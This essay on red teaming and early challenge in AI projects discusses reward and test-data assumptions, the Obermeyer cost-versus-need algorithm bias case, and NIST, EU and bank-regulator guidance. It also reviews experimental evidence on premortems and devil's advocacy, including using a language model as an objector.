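**The reward measures what the developer wants.** The rewards in post-training often depend on human ratings. Suppose raters compare two replies to a patient with stomach pain. One reply gives a confident explanation at once, and the other asks where the pain is and when it started. If raters usually prefer the confident reply, training will teach the symptom checker to stop asking questions. That would be a problem because participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study often left out information.

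A red team could ask doctors to judge whether a few hundred highly rewarded replies would lead patients to the right care, and then examine the cases where the doctors' judgments conflict with the reward. One check before training is not enough, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns the highest reward, including odd replies that were too rare to appear in the first sample. A reward that works well on ordinary replies can therefore work badly on the replies the model learns to produce.

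**The data match the users.** Suppose the symptom checker gives bad advice in 1% of conversations where the patient describes the symptoms clearly and in 15% where the description is vague. If 90% of the test conversations are clear, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%.

If only 40% of real patients write clearly, the same model has an error rate of

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.4%.

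These figures are invented, but the effect is general. The developer can measure both error rates correctly and still be wrong about the product, because the assumption that matters is the 90%. The developer can check that assumption by collecting a small sample of messages from the product's intended users before deciding what data to buy.

If 3,000 independent test conversations produce no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, since a clean result would occur about 5% of the time at that rate. A million conversations could include about 1,000 dangerous ones. This limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Another 3,000 clean conversations of the same kind would lower it, but they wouldn't show how the system responds to patients who write differently.

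*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) shows a way to challenge this assumption systematically. The study collected 240 testing practices and worked out what each one presupposes about the system under test. It kept only the eight assumptions that descriptions of the methods stated or directly implied. For each, it recorded how an AI agent could violate the assumption and what would follow for a military commander. This is in effect a key assumptions check on the tests themselves. A company could do the same with its own test suite in far less time, since it would have far fewer practices to examine.

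### A real case: predicting cost to find the sick

An algorithm that many American hospitals used illustrates how these challenges might have applied to a real system. Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so software scores patients to find those who would benefit most.

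*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White ones. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

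At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while White patients with the same score had 3.8. The gap arose because the score was designed to predict cost. At the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year, partly because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

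**Design.** The developers had to decide what the score should predict. Let N stand for a patient's need and C for the cost of their care, and suppose that C = aN, where a is how much the health system spends per unit of need. A programme that admits everyone whose cost exceeds a threshold t admits those for whom

N > t / a.

Suppose an algorithm selects patients by predicted cost, and the ratio of cost to need is 1 for one group and 0.75 for another. Patients in the second group must then be a third sicker to be selected, even if the algorithm doesn't know anyone's race. These values are illustrative, and real costs are not so neatly proportional to need. In a key assumptions check, a team could have examined the assumption that "patients who will cost more need more help" and asked for whom it might be false.

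**Training.** An obvious fairness test, comparing the algorithm's accuracy for Black and White patients, would have missed the problem because both the algorithm and the test used cost as the standard. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a reviewer who relied on that test would probably have approved it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three versions on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked highest by the version that predicted total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. A developer could have made this comparison before choosing a version to sell.

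**Deployment.** A hospital that bought the product had its patients' medical records, so it could have compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced this excess by 84%.

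The main assumptions, including two that Obermeyer and colleagues did not set out to test, would fit in a short table.

| Assumption | How it could be false | Check | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future cost reflects need (design) | Some sick people get little care and so cost little | Compare costs for equally sick patients in different groups | What the score should predict |
| Leaving out race prevents racial bias (design) | Cost already reflects unequal access | Compare the health of each group at the same score | Whether to approve the design |
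| Past claims describe future patients (training) | People who were recently uninsured have short records | Test the model separately on people with short records | What further data to collect |
| Accurate predictions mean that the model works (training) | The target itself is wrong | Train versions on other targets and compare whom they select | Whether the model is ready to sell |
| Doctors will catch anyone the score misses (deployment) | Doctors don't receive a prompt about low-scoring patients | Review a random sample of patients below the referral line | Where to set the cutoffs and whether to keep the product |

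### Why the right question looks obvious now

That table is easy to write with hindsight. The developers could not have known which row would matter, and they had sensible reasons for choosing cost. Care-management programmes are partly meant to save money, and costs are easy to obtain and compare, whereas "need" has no agreed unit. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that health systems applied tools of this general kind to some 200 million Americans a year, so many competent people had seen nothing wrong with the approach.

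A red team at the time might have listed 40 assumptions and had time to check five. Choosing at random would have given it a one in eight chance of checking whether cost reflects need. It could have improved those odds by asking how much of the plan depended on each assumption, as in the Army's "string of pearls" exercise, because every score the product generated relied on cost as a measure of need. But a hospital administrator on the team might have ranked the assumption last on the grounds that everyone in the business already used cost.

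The case establishes that the assumption was false, that it mattered, and that someone could have checked it using existing records, but not whether a red team would have done so. A fair test would give people the original plans without revealing the outcome and count how many raised the problem. Researchers have tested tools for foreseeing harm with developers, though usually on invented or unfinished products.

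### What official texts ask for

Governments and regulators have begun to ask for some of these practices, generally in mild terms. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends policies that foster a "critical thinking and safety-first mindset" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. It also recommends that organisations check their assumptions about where and how people will use a system, then make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. These recommendations cover the right decisions at the right time, but an organisation could meet the one about mindset with staff training alone.

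Version 1.0 of NIST's framework is still current, but the agency is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". The instruction does not cover critical thinking, but it may affect the framework's advice to involve people with varied backgrounds in decisions, which is one of its few defences against groupthink.

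The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that concerns red teaming, and it covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

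Companies that sign must develop scenarios for each "systemic risk", such as a large cyberattack or a loss of human control, and use them to work out how the harm could happen. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Before release they must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement, explains their assumptions about how people will use the model, and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report.

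That last requirement comes close to combining a key assumptions check with indicators. For instance, a company that relies on its model being unable to plan an attack unaided would have to name the circumstances that might change this, such as giving the model new tools. It couldn't then add the tools and quietly leave the report unchanged.

The code has gaps. Each company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be, and nobody from outside the project has to write them. (Whether scenarios work better as full narratives is a separate research question.) The European Commission requires the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, with lighter evaluations along the way, so a company could write its scenarios after it had finished training. The code mentions open "challenge of decisions" only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and it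 lists "red-teaming" as a way to evaluate a model, next to "other methods of adversarial testing".

American bank regulators have defined what makes a challenge useful. Banks use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, and since 2011 regulators have wanted people who did not build a model to question it. Three agencies jointly replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and "effect appropriate changes" from development to monitoring. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

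By this definition, even a brilliant criticism is not an effective challenge if it changes nothing. The definition therefore requires at least level 3 (plan or document changed), whereas NIST's recommendation about mindset does not require even level 1. The condition about standing also covers what Majumdar and colleagues' six recommendations leave out, and it resembles the Army school's insistence on "top cover".

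The guidance does not apply to the systems that most people now mean by AI. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would cover an older kind of predictive model, similar to the care-management algorithm, if a bank used it to score borrowers. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. However, the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

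The same office addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI, announced a framework for bank examiners. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" as one of 16 components. It suggests that banks may need more independent validation where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. Potential damage is a sensible basis for deciding which systems to red-team. But the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

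Outside banking, structured techniques remain uncommon in AI risk assessment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control often use structured analytic techniques and related methods for risks that have not yet occurred, but that AI risk assessment does not yet use them widely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public information, recommends two such techniques, key assumptions checks and analysis of competing hypotheses. It argues that the same model poses different risks in a defence ministry and in a hospital's supply chain, so an analyst who applies one standard list of threats to both will miss some.

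### Is early challenge worth the delay?

The main objection to these proposals is that early red teaming is speculative and slows development. At the start of a project there is no model to examine, so a red team can only imagine what might go wrong, and most of what it imagines will never happen. Engineers still have to answer each concern, which delays the product for people who would benefit from it and may let a competitor launch first.

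*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses a version of this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Early measures against a risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or even unable to act. The dilemma concerns risks to society, but a company planning a product faces a smaller version of it.

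The usual reply is that changes cost least early on. A team can replace one sentence in a design document in a minute, but it may have to repeat pre-training to replace what a model has learned. Whether this justifies an early review depends on the numbers. Let p be the probability that the review finds a real flaw that the team would otherwise discover only late. Let E be the cost of correcting it early, L the cost of correcting it late, R the cost of the review and F the expected cost of chasing false alarms. The review pays for itself if

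p × (L − E) > R + F.

Suppose the review takes 10 working days and false alarms take another 20. If an early correction would take 20 days and a late one 400, the review saves time on average when p is above 30/380, or about 8%. If the late correction would take only 50 days, p would have to exceed 100%, so the review could never save time on average. These numbers are invented, but both situations occur. A bad choice of training data can take a very long time to undo, whereas a developer can often add a missing filter after the model is finished. Early challenge should therefore concentrate on choices that are hard to reverse.

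The care-management algorithm complicates the reply, because correcting it late does not seem to have been especially hard. The manufacturer already had the data and could train a new version to predict something else. The delay did more harm to the sick patients who missed out on extra help than to the manufacturer, and that harm would not have appeared in the manufacturer's accounts. If L covers only the developer's own expenses, a developer who follows the formula will do too little early challenge on any product whose failures hurt other people.

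The objection is strongest on p, which nobody has measured for AI projects. Majumdar and colleagues give no estimate, and defenders of early red teaming can't assume that it is high. A company can, however, keep R and F small. A key assumptions check takes little effort, and Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team finds. Work can also continue despite a speculative concern if someone can turn the concern into a question that existing data would answer. For example, an analyst with access to the hospital's records could have tested the concern that "cost may be a poor measure of need" by comparing costs for equally sick patients while the engineers carried on.

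## Experiments on imagining that a plan has failed

Nobody has measured how often an early review of an AI project finds a real flaw. But researchers have run experiments on one cheap kind of early review, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. *The premortem*, a chapter by Collins on the technique, calls the literature "thin". In several experiments, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan. Fewer experiments examined whether the plan improved, and none recorded whether anyone then called it off.

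### How 30% more reasons became 30% more accuracy

People who recommend the premortem often cite a figure of 30%, which comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on how people explain events. Some participants considered an event that might happen, and others imagined that it had certainly happened. Collins reports that certainty led people to give about 30% more reasons for the event. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good.

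In the 2007 article that recommended the premortem to managers, Klein cited this paper as evidence that the exercise makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The word "correctly" is a problem, because checking whether a reason is correct requires waiting for the outcome and finding out what caused it.

Counting the reasons a team gives for why a launch might fail doesn't show how many of them are real dangers. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons, four of which are real dangers, and lists 13 after a premortem. If the three additions are fanciful, the team has found no more real dangers, and the share of its list that deserves attention has dropped from 40% to 31%. If all three are real, it has found 75% more real dangers.

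The claim later grew again in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper that credits the 1989 study with a 30% gain in "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes". That would be a gain in forecasting whether something will happen, not in explaining why. An AI company that believed this version might expect a premortem to improve its estimate of whether a model is safe to release, but Mitchell and colleagues never tested for such an effect.

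### Confidence falls

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the premortem method by having 178 university students assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, lists the five conditions as a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique and a control. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list.

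The comparison with the cons-only list is the most interesting because both exercises ask people to look for faults. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's larger effect partly to its focus on failure and partly to telling people that the failure has definitely happened, which a list of cons doesn't do.

Klein invented the premortem, so it would be useful to see the result replicated by people with less invested in it. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott provide a partial check in a research poster, which shares one author with the 2010 study. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. The students rated their confidence that this plan would succeed from 0 to 100. Some then imagined that it had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the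 rest did an unrelated task. When the students rated the plan again, confidence had fallen most among those who had imagined failure. The effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention.

In a second experiment, with 43 students, group premortems lowered confidence no more than premortems done alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but it offers some support for individual premortems when developers are short of meeting time.

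The largest test came from a separate team. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people recruited online. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then explained an imagined failure. Others explained an imagined success, explained an outcome that the researchers had not described as good or bad, or did nothing. Premortems again lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with imagining success. (That comparison flatters the premortem, since imagining success may raise confidence.)

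Gandhi and colleagues also coded the reasons people gave. After a premortem, people put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. When people then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction, the premortem group was no more likely to take it.

Premortems may let a team overlook its own mistakes. Klein's article describes one at a very large company, for a billion-dollar sustainability project. One executive imagined that the project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency that had revised its policies. Both reasons are plausible and worth planning for, but neither requires anyone in the room to have made a mistake. An AI team could likewise list problems caused by regulators, competitors and malicious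 users and never mention that it hadn't read its test results closely.

### When lower confidence is an improvement

Lower confidence helps only people who were too confident to begin with. Suppose a plan's true chance of success is p and the team's estimate is q. A standard measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The expected score is

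p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The team can affect only the first term on the right. If a premortem lowers the estimate by d, the expected error shrinks when (q − d − p)² is less than (q − p)², which simplifies to

q − p > d / 2.

If a premortem lowers a team's estimate of a plan's chance of success, the new estimate is more accurate only if the team was overconfident by more than half the size of the cut. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% improves the estimate only if the true chance is below 70%. If the true chance is 75%, the error grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

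Not everyone is overconfident. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, asked people to judge their own performance on a general-knowledge quiz. An unexpected gift put some of them in a good mood and made them overconfident, but the control group was well calibrated. A premortem that lowered the control group's confidence would have made its judgements less accurate. The quiz was of medium difficulty, though, and people tend to overestimate their own results most on hard tasks. Training a model more capable than any before it is hard, so overconfidence is plausible there, but a quiz is weak evidence for it.

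The research seems to have been little known. In the same paper, Koellinger and Treffers wrote that they could find no empirical evidence that premortems work, although Veinott and colleagues had presented such evidence five years earlier at a conference on information systems for crisis response.

Even a justified fall in confidence may leave the decision where it was. If a launch would bring a benefit B when it succeeds and a loss L when it fails, the company should go ahead when

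p > L / (B + L).

A drop in confidence that a launch will succeed changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold for launching, so its size is a poor guide to its practical importance. With equal stakes the threshold is 50%, and a fall from 80% to 60% changes nothing. If failure would do nine times as much damage as success would do good, the threshold is 90%. The same fall still changes nothing, because the company should already have stopped at 80%, but a fall from 92% to 88% should stop the launch.

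In the flu experiment, confidence rose again after the students wrote solutions to the problems they had found, and it rose most in the premortem group. This is reasonable if the solutions would work, but nobody had tried them. The makers of the invented symptom checker might likewise worry that patients will leave out symptoms, write down "add follow-up questions" and feel more confident before anyone has checked that patients answer the questions. A team that records its confidence only at the end of the session could miss the earlier fall.

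A more basic limitation of the flu and password experiments is that everyone in each one judged the same plan, so the results can't show whether premortems help people tell good plans from bad ones. A manager deciding whether to launch needs a premortem to lower confidence more in a bad plan than in a good one. Perhaps imagining a failure makes failure easier to picture, whatever the plan. If so, a company could get the same benefit by subtracting 15 points from every estimate.

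### Whether the reasons get better

The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, whose results also appeared in a 2016 article with Willy and Bischoff. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Gallop randomly assigned them to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

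A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change was classed as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both measures. According to Collins's summary, the premortem teams produced more quality risks and more effective changes to the plan.

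The panel could also check some of the teams' answers against known risks, because the scenario came from a historical case in which the people responsible had missed some rare and potentially catastrophic ones. Premortem teams were more successful at identifying these missed risks. This is close to the fair test of foresight that the care-management case lacked, and it supports Klein's word "correctly" much better than the 1989 paper does.

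It is still only one case. Each team worked on a single list, so the relevant sample size is the number of teams. With 101 people in teams of four to six, there were between 17 and 25 teams, so roughly ten used each technique. The scoring also rewarded creativity, which is only partly useful because a project may fail from a mundane flaw.

An earlier experiment had similar results. In 2009, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa worked with 111 auditors from a "Big Four" accounting firm. According to Dickinson, those who used a premortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

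Brainstorming is a fairly weak comparison, however, because it doesn't direct people towards failure. Two laboratory studies at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a more similar method, the worst-case scenario method. In one, 72 people from university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The number of reasons for failure and the number of solutions did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the methods, although the reasons fell into different categories. In the other, 82 people assessed a complex plan that was new to them, and those who used the premortem gave more reasons for failure.

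An AI team would be judging its own plan, as the 72 participants did. A company that already asks "what is the worst that could happen?" may therefore gain less from a premortem than the comparison with brainstorming suggests. Premortems may still help teams judge their own plans, since the studies differed in other ways and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally effective.

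### Changed plans and better results

An outdoor study at the same university tested the method on people who had to carry out their own plans. *Premortem light* (2016) describes small teams of army cadets who completed six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. This early report covers 48 cadets, and the final analysis covers 52. When teams used the premortem, they made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on an approach that wasn't working, and they took no longer overall.

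Fewer errors count as an improved outcome (level 5), which studies in this literature rarely report. Each team used both methods, so differences in ability between teams can't easily explain the result. But the cadets knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one. An error in a field challenge also shows up within minutes and has minor consequences.

A related technique gave a similar result in a larger experiment. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team spends five to seven minutes discussing what it expects, what it wants to achieve, what could help, what could get in the way and what it will do. They randomly assigned 119 teams of three to hold a preview or not, then gave them 20 puzzles to solve in a fixed time. Teams that held a preview solved an average of 9.20 puzzles, compared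 with 8.03 for the others. Only one of the five questions concerned obstacles, and the comparison teams had no discussion at all, so the gain may have come mostly from talking before starting rather than from imagining failure.

Evidence from real projects is less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team came up with 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but "surprisingly few" teams then simplified their designs.

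The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the teams would have done without a premortem. They may have disliked the obvious remedy of making a smaller game because it was not the game they wanted to make. AI developers could easily do the same. Adding a filter or a monitoring tool lets a project continue as planned, whereas training a smaller model or dropping a feature means giving up part of what made the project attractive.

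The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), liked the method but guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted would lead people to make beneficial tweaks, not abandon it. The game teams' results suggest that even a large tweak may be too much to expect.

The table gives the highest level of effect for which each study has evidence.

| Study | Compared with | Result | Level |
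|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Treating the event as uncertain | About 30% more reasons | 1 |
| Trotman and colleagues | Brainstorming | More and better fraud risks | 1 |
| Laboratory study, 72 people | Worst-case scenario method | No significant difference in number of reasons or solutions | No advantage at level 1 |
| Laboratory study, 82 people | Worst-case scenario method | More reasons | 1 |
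| Veinott and colleagues | Two kinds of list, critique, control | Larger fall in confidence | 2 |
| Keysor and colleagues | Imagined success, unrelated task | Larger fall in confidence | 2 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Imagined success, neutral exercise, nothing | Lower confidence, no extra action | 2 |
| Gallop | Brainstorming | Better risks and better changes to a plan | 3, on paper |
| Roose and colleagues | Nothing | Revised plans, few of them scaled back | 3, with no comparison group |
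| Cadet exercises | Usual way of checking plans | Fewer errors | 5, in an exercise |

Evidence for level 4, a changed decision to proceed, is missing. Neither experiment could have shown it, because the cadets had to attempt their challenges and the defence engineers were improving a plan on paper. Some organisations also avoid leaving evidence. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems on national security strategy, say they hold them quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. A company worried about lawsuits has a similar reason to avoid written records. Miller and Rosenblum also warn that participants may use a premortem to weaken a plan or delay the process, and that a plan with very little risk may have little benefit.

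### What carries over to training or releasing a model

Gallop's engineers are the closest match to an AI team because they had relevant experience and their task was to add a new component to an existing system, much as a developer might give a released model access to a new tool. The result gives reason to expect that an AI team would find better risks in a 45-minute premortem than in a brainstorming session of the same length. It is weak evidence of whether the team would act on those risks, since the engineers had no deadline to meet and had not spent a year working on the torpedo.

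Pressure of that kind could weaken or strengthen the results. People who have already reserved the chips for a training run, or told investors when it will finish, may explain away a concern that a student would accept. But a premortem is also supposed to bring out what people know but haven't dared to say. The laboratory studies that used unfamiliar plans could not reproduce this, because students reading about a flu epidemic had nothing to hide. A team whose members are keeping quiet about a problem might therefore benefit more than the students did. In one premortem Klein describes, a senior executive pointed out that a research project would have no time to prepare its business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had mentioned this in a 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly revised the plan.

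Novel failures are a further problem. The missed risks in the torpedo case had already occurred once, and an experienced engineer might know of something similar. But a model with new abilities may fail in a way that nobody on the team has seen, and Schollaert and colleagues admit that they don't know how far people can mentally simulate extremely uncertain situations. For now, a premortem is more likely to catch ordinary failures of AI projects, such as a test set that doesn't resemble the users, than unprecedented ones.

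A developer that launches many small features could test premortems on its own decisions. It could randomly assign each launch to a premortem or an ordinary review of the same length, and have each team write down beforehand whether it intends to go ahead. After a year, it could compare how many launches each group postponed and how many of those that went ahead later needed an urgent repair. This would test whether premortems affect the decision to proceed and give some sign of whether any changes were for the better. It would not work for the largest training runs, because no company does enough of them.

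## Experiments on devil's advocates and competing hypotheses

Researchers have also run controlled experiments on devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses, mostly with students, managers and intelligence analysts. Having a devil's advocate usually works better than having no challenge, but people think harder when the person objecting seems to believe the objection. Filling in a table of competing hypotheses has done little to make people's conclusions more accurate.

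### Critics against consensus

During the 1980s, management researchers compared devil's advocacy with two other ways for a group to choose a business strategy: consensus, in which members talk until they agree, and dialectical inquiry, in which a critic attacks the plan and must also propose a rival one. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared all three in a laboratory study of fast-rising middle managers. They followed the managers over time because a method that feels awkward at first may work differently with practice.

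Earlier studies had found that groups using either kind of criticism made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) investigated why in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. Groups with a critic produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members' average, and the researchers concluded that criticism makes fuller use of what each person can do. An AI company's launch review could benefit in the same way, because a security engineer, a lawyer and a doctor each know things that the others don't, and a group that stops at the first acceptable plan may never hear most of what they know.

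In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments on devil's advocacy in a meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry also improved group performance over approaches in which experts give advice and nobody opposes it, though these are fairly easy to outperform.

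Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry left them in a better long-term position than either alternative tested. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) warned that much of the research relied on one kind of laboratory task, in which people learn to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. The order in which participants saw the material may have affected the results. A company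 choosing between the two methods could reasonably pick whichever its staff will use.

Better recommendations from a laboratory group are an improvement on paper (level 3). De Dreu and Weingart caution that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies, so an appointed critic may do little good where the safety and product teams are already in serious conflict.

### The same words from someone who means them

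The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) is Nemeth's own account of two experiments on the question.

In the earlier experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Pretests had shown that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000. Each then read arguments that appeared to come from the other three members but were written by the researchers. In some groups, everyone agreed on a low award. In others, one member argued for a high award as a sincere opinion. In the remaining groups, that member made the same argument after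 the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of the case material or other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Participants who had faced a devil's advocate considered the two sides less evenly and listed more thoughts defending their original position than the first group did.

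In the follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether it helps if the group knows what the advocate really believes. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. An accomplice of the researchers typed the same objections every time. Some groups thought the objections were sincere. Others knew the objections came from a devil's advocate, whose real opinion was unknown, the opposite of the argument, or the same as it.

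Sincere dissent led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate significantly changed the number or quality of solutions. Even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument, the advocate was less effective than a person who made the same argument without being asked.

That result should worry a manager who wants to make good use of a sceptic. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the invented symptom checker isn't ready, and the manager appoints the researcher as devil's advocate for the launch meeting. The appointment gives colleagues a reason to treat a sincere warning as part of the procedure. The manager would probably do better to let the researcher speak as a colleague who disagrees.

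The "authentic" dissenter in these experiments also followed a script, so the researchers varied only whether the dissenter appeared sincere. A person who really holds the minority view can respond to objections, find new arguments and persist, which the script did not allow. Real dissent may therefore have a larger effect than the experiments found, though it may have a smaller one if colleagues suspect the dissenter of defending a department's budget.

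### Why role-playing might fail

In Nemeth's explanation, an objection prompts listeners to think of replies. If the objector might be right, they have to check those replies, and they find that some are weak. They have less reason to check when the objector is acting, because there is nobody to persuade, so they come away with new arguments for what they already believed.

*Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, instead attributes the problem to the advocate, who has little to gain by pressing a minority view they don't hold and often gives up too easily. This is plausible in an office, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, because the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used exactly the same words.

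Nemeth's account gives only limited support to the claim, which people sometimes cite this research to prove, that devil's advocacy backfires, leaving a group worse off than no challenge would. In the compensation experiment, the extra defensive thinking was relative to sincere dissent, and in the management experiment the advocates made no significant difference. Artner and colleagues do mention academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes increased confidence in the favoured hypothesis. Backfiring is therefore possible, but devil's advocacy seems more likely just to waste time.

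The 1980s studies favour devil's advocates and Nemeth's do not, but they used different comparisons and outcomes. An appointed critic can be better than consensus and still worse than a sincere dissenter. The strategy studies measured the quality of a group's recommendations, while Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, which show at most that people raised new ideas (level 1). The case had no correct answer, so nobody could check whether the compensation was right.

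A critic can help by making other people reconsider or by finding a fault that nobody had noticed, and these studies did not separate the two. Making people reconsider seems to depend on the critic appearing sincere, but a newly found fault should be useful no matter who finds it. If a devil's advocate discovers that a model's test questions leaked into its training data, the team has learned something important, even though everyone knows that the advocate was assigned the role. Nemeth's experiments could not measure this benefit because their scripts gave every group the same information. An AI company that appoints a devil's advocate should therefore provide access to the data and a few days to examine it, since an advocate who only gets a slot at the end of the launch meeting has little chance of finding anything new.

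### A language model as the advocate

An AI developer could use a language model as an inexpensive devil's advocate, since it can argue against any plan at any hour without risking anyone's career. Nemeth's experiments are closer to this case than most office meetings are, because participants saw only typed comments on a screen. If people reconsider only when they think the objector is sincere, a model openly instructed to object should do no better than a human role-player. A company could make the objections seem sincere by hiding their source, but staff would trust later objections less once they found out.

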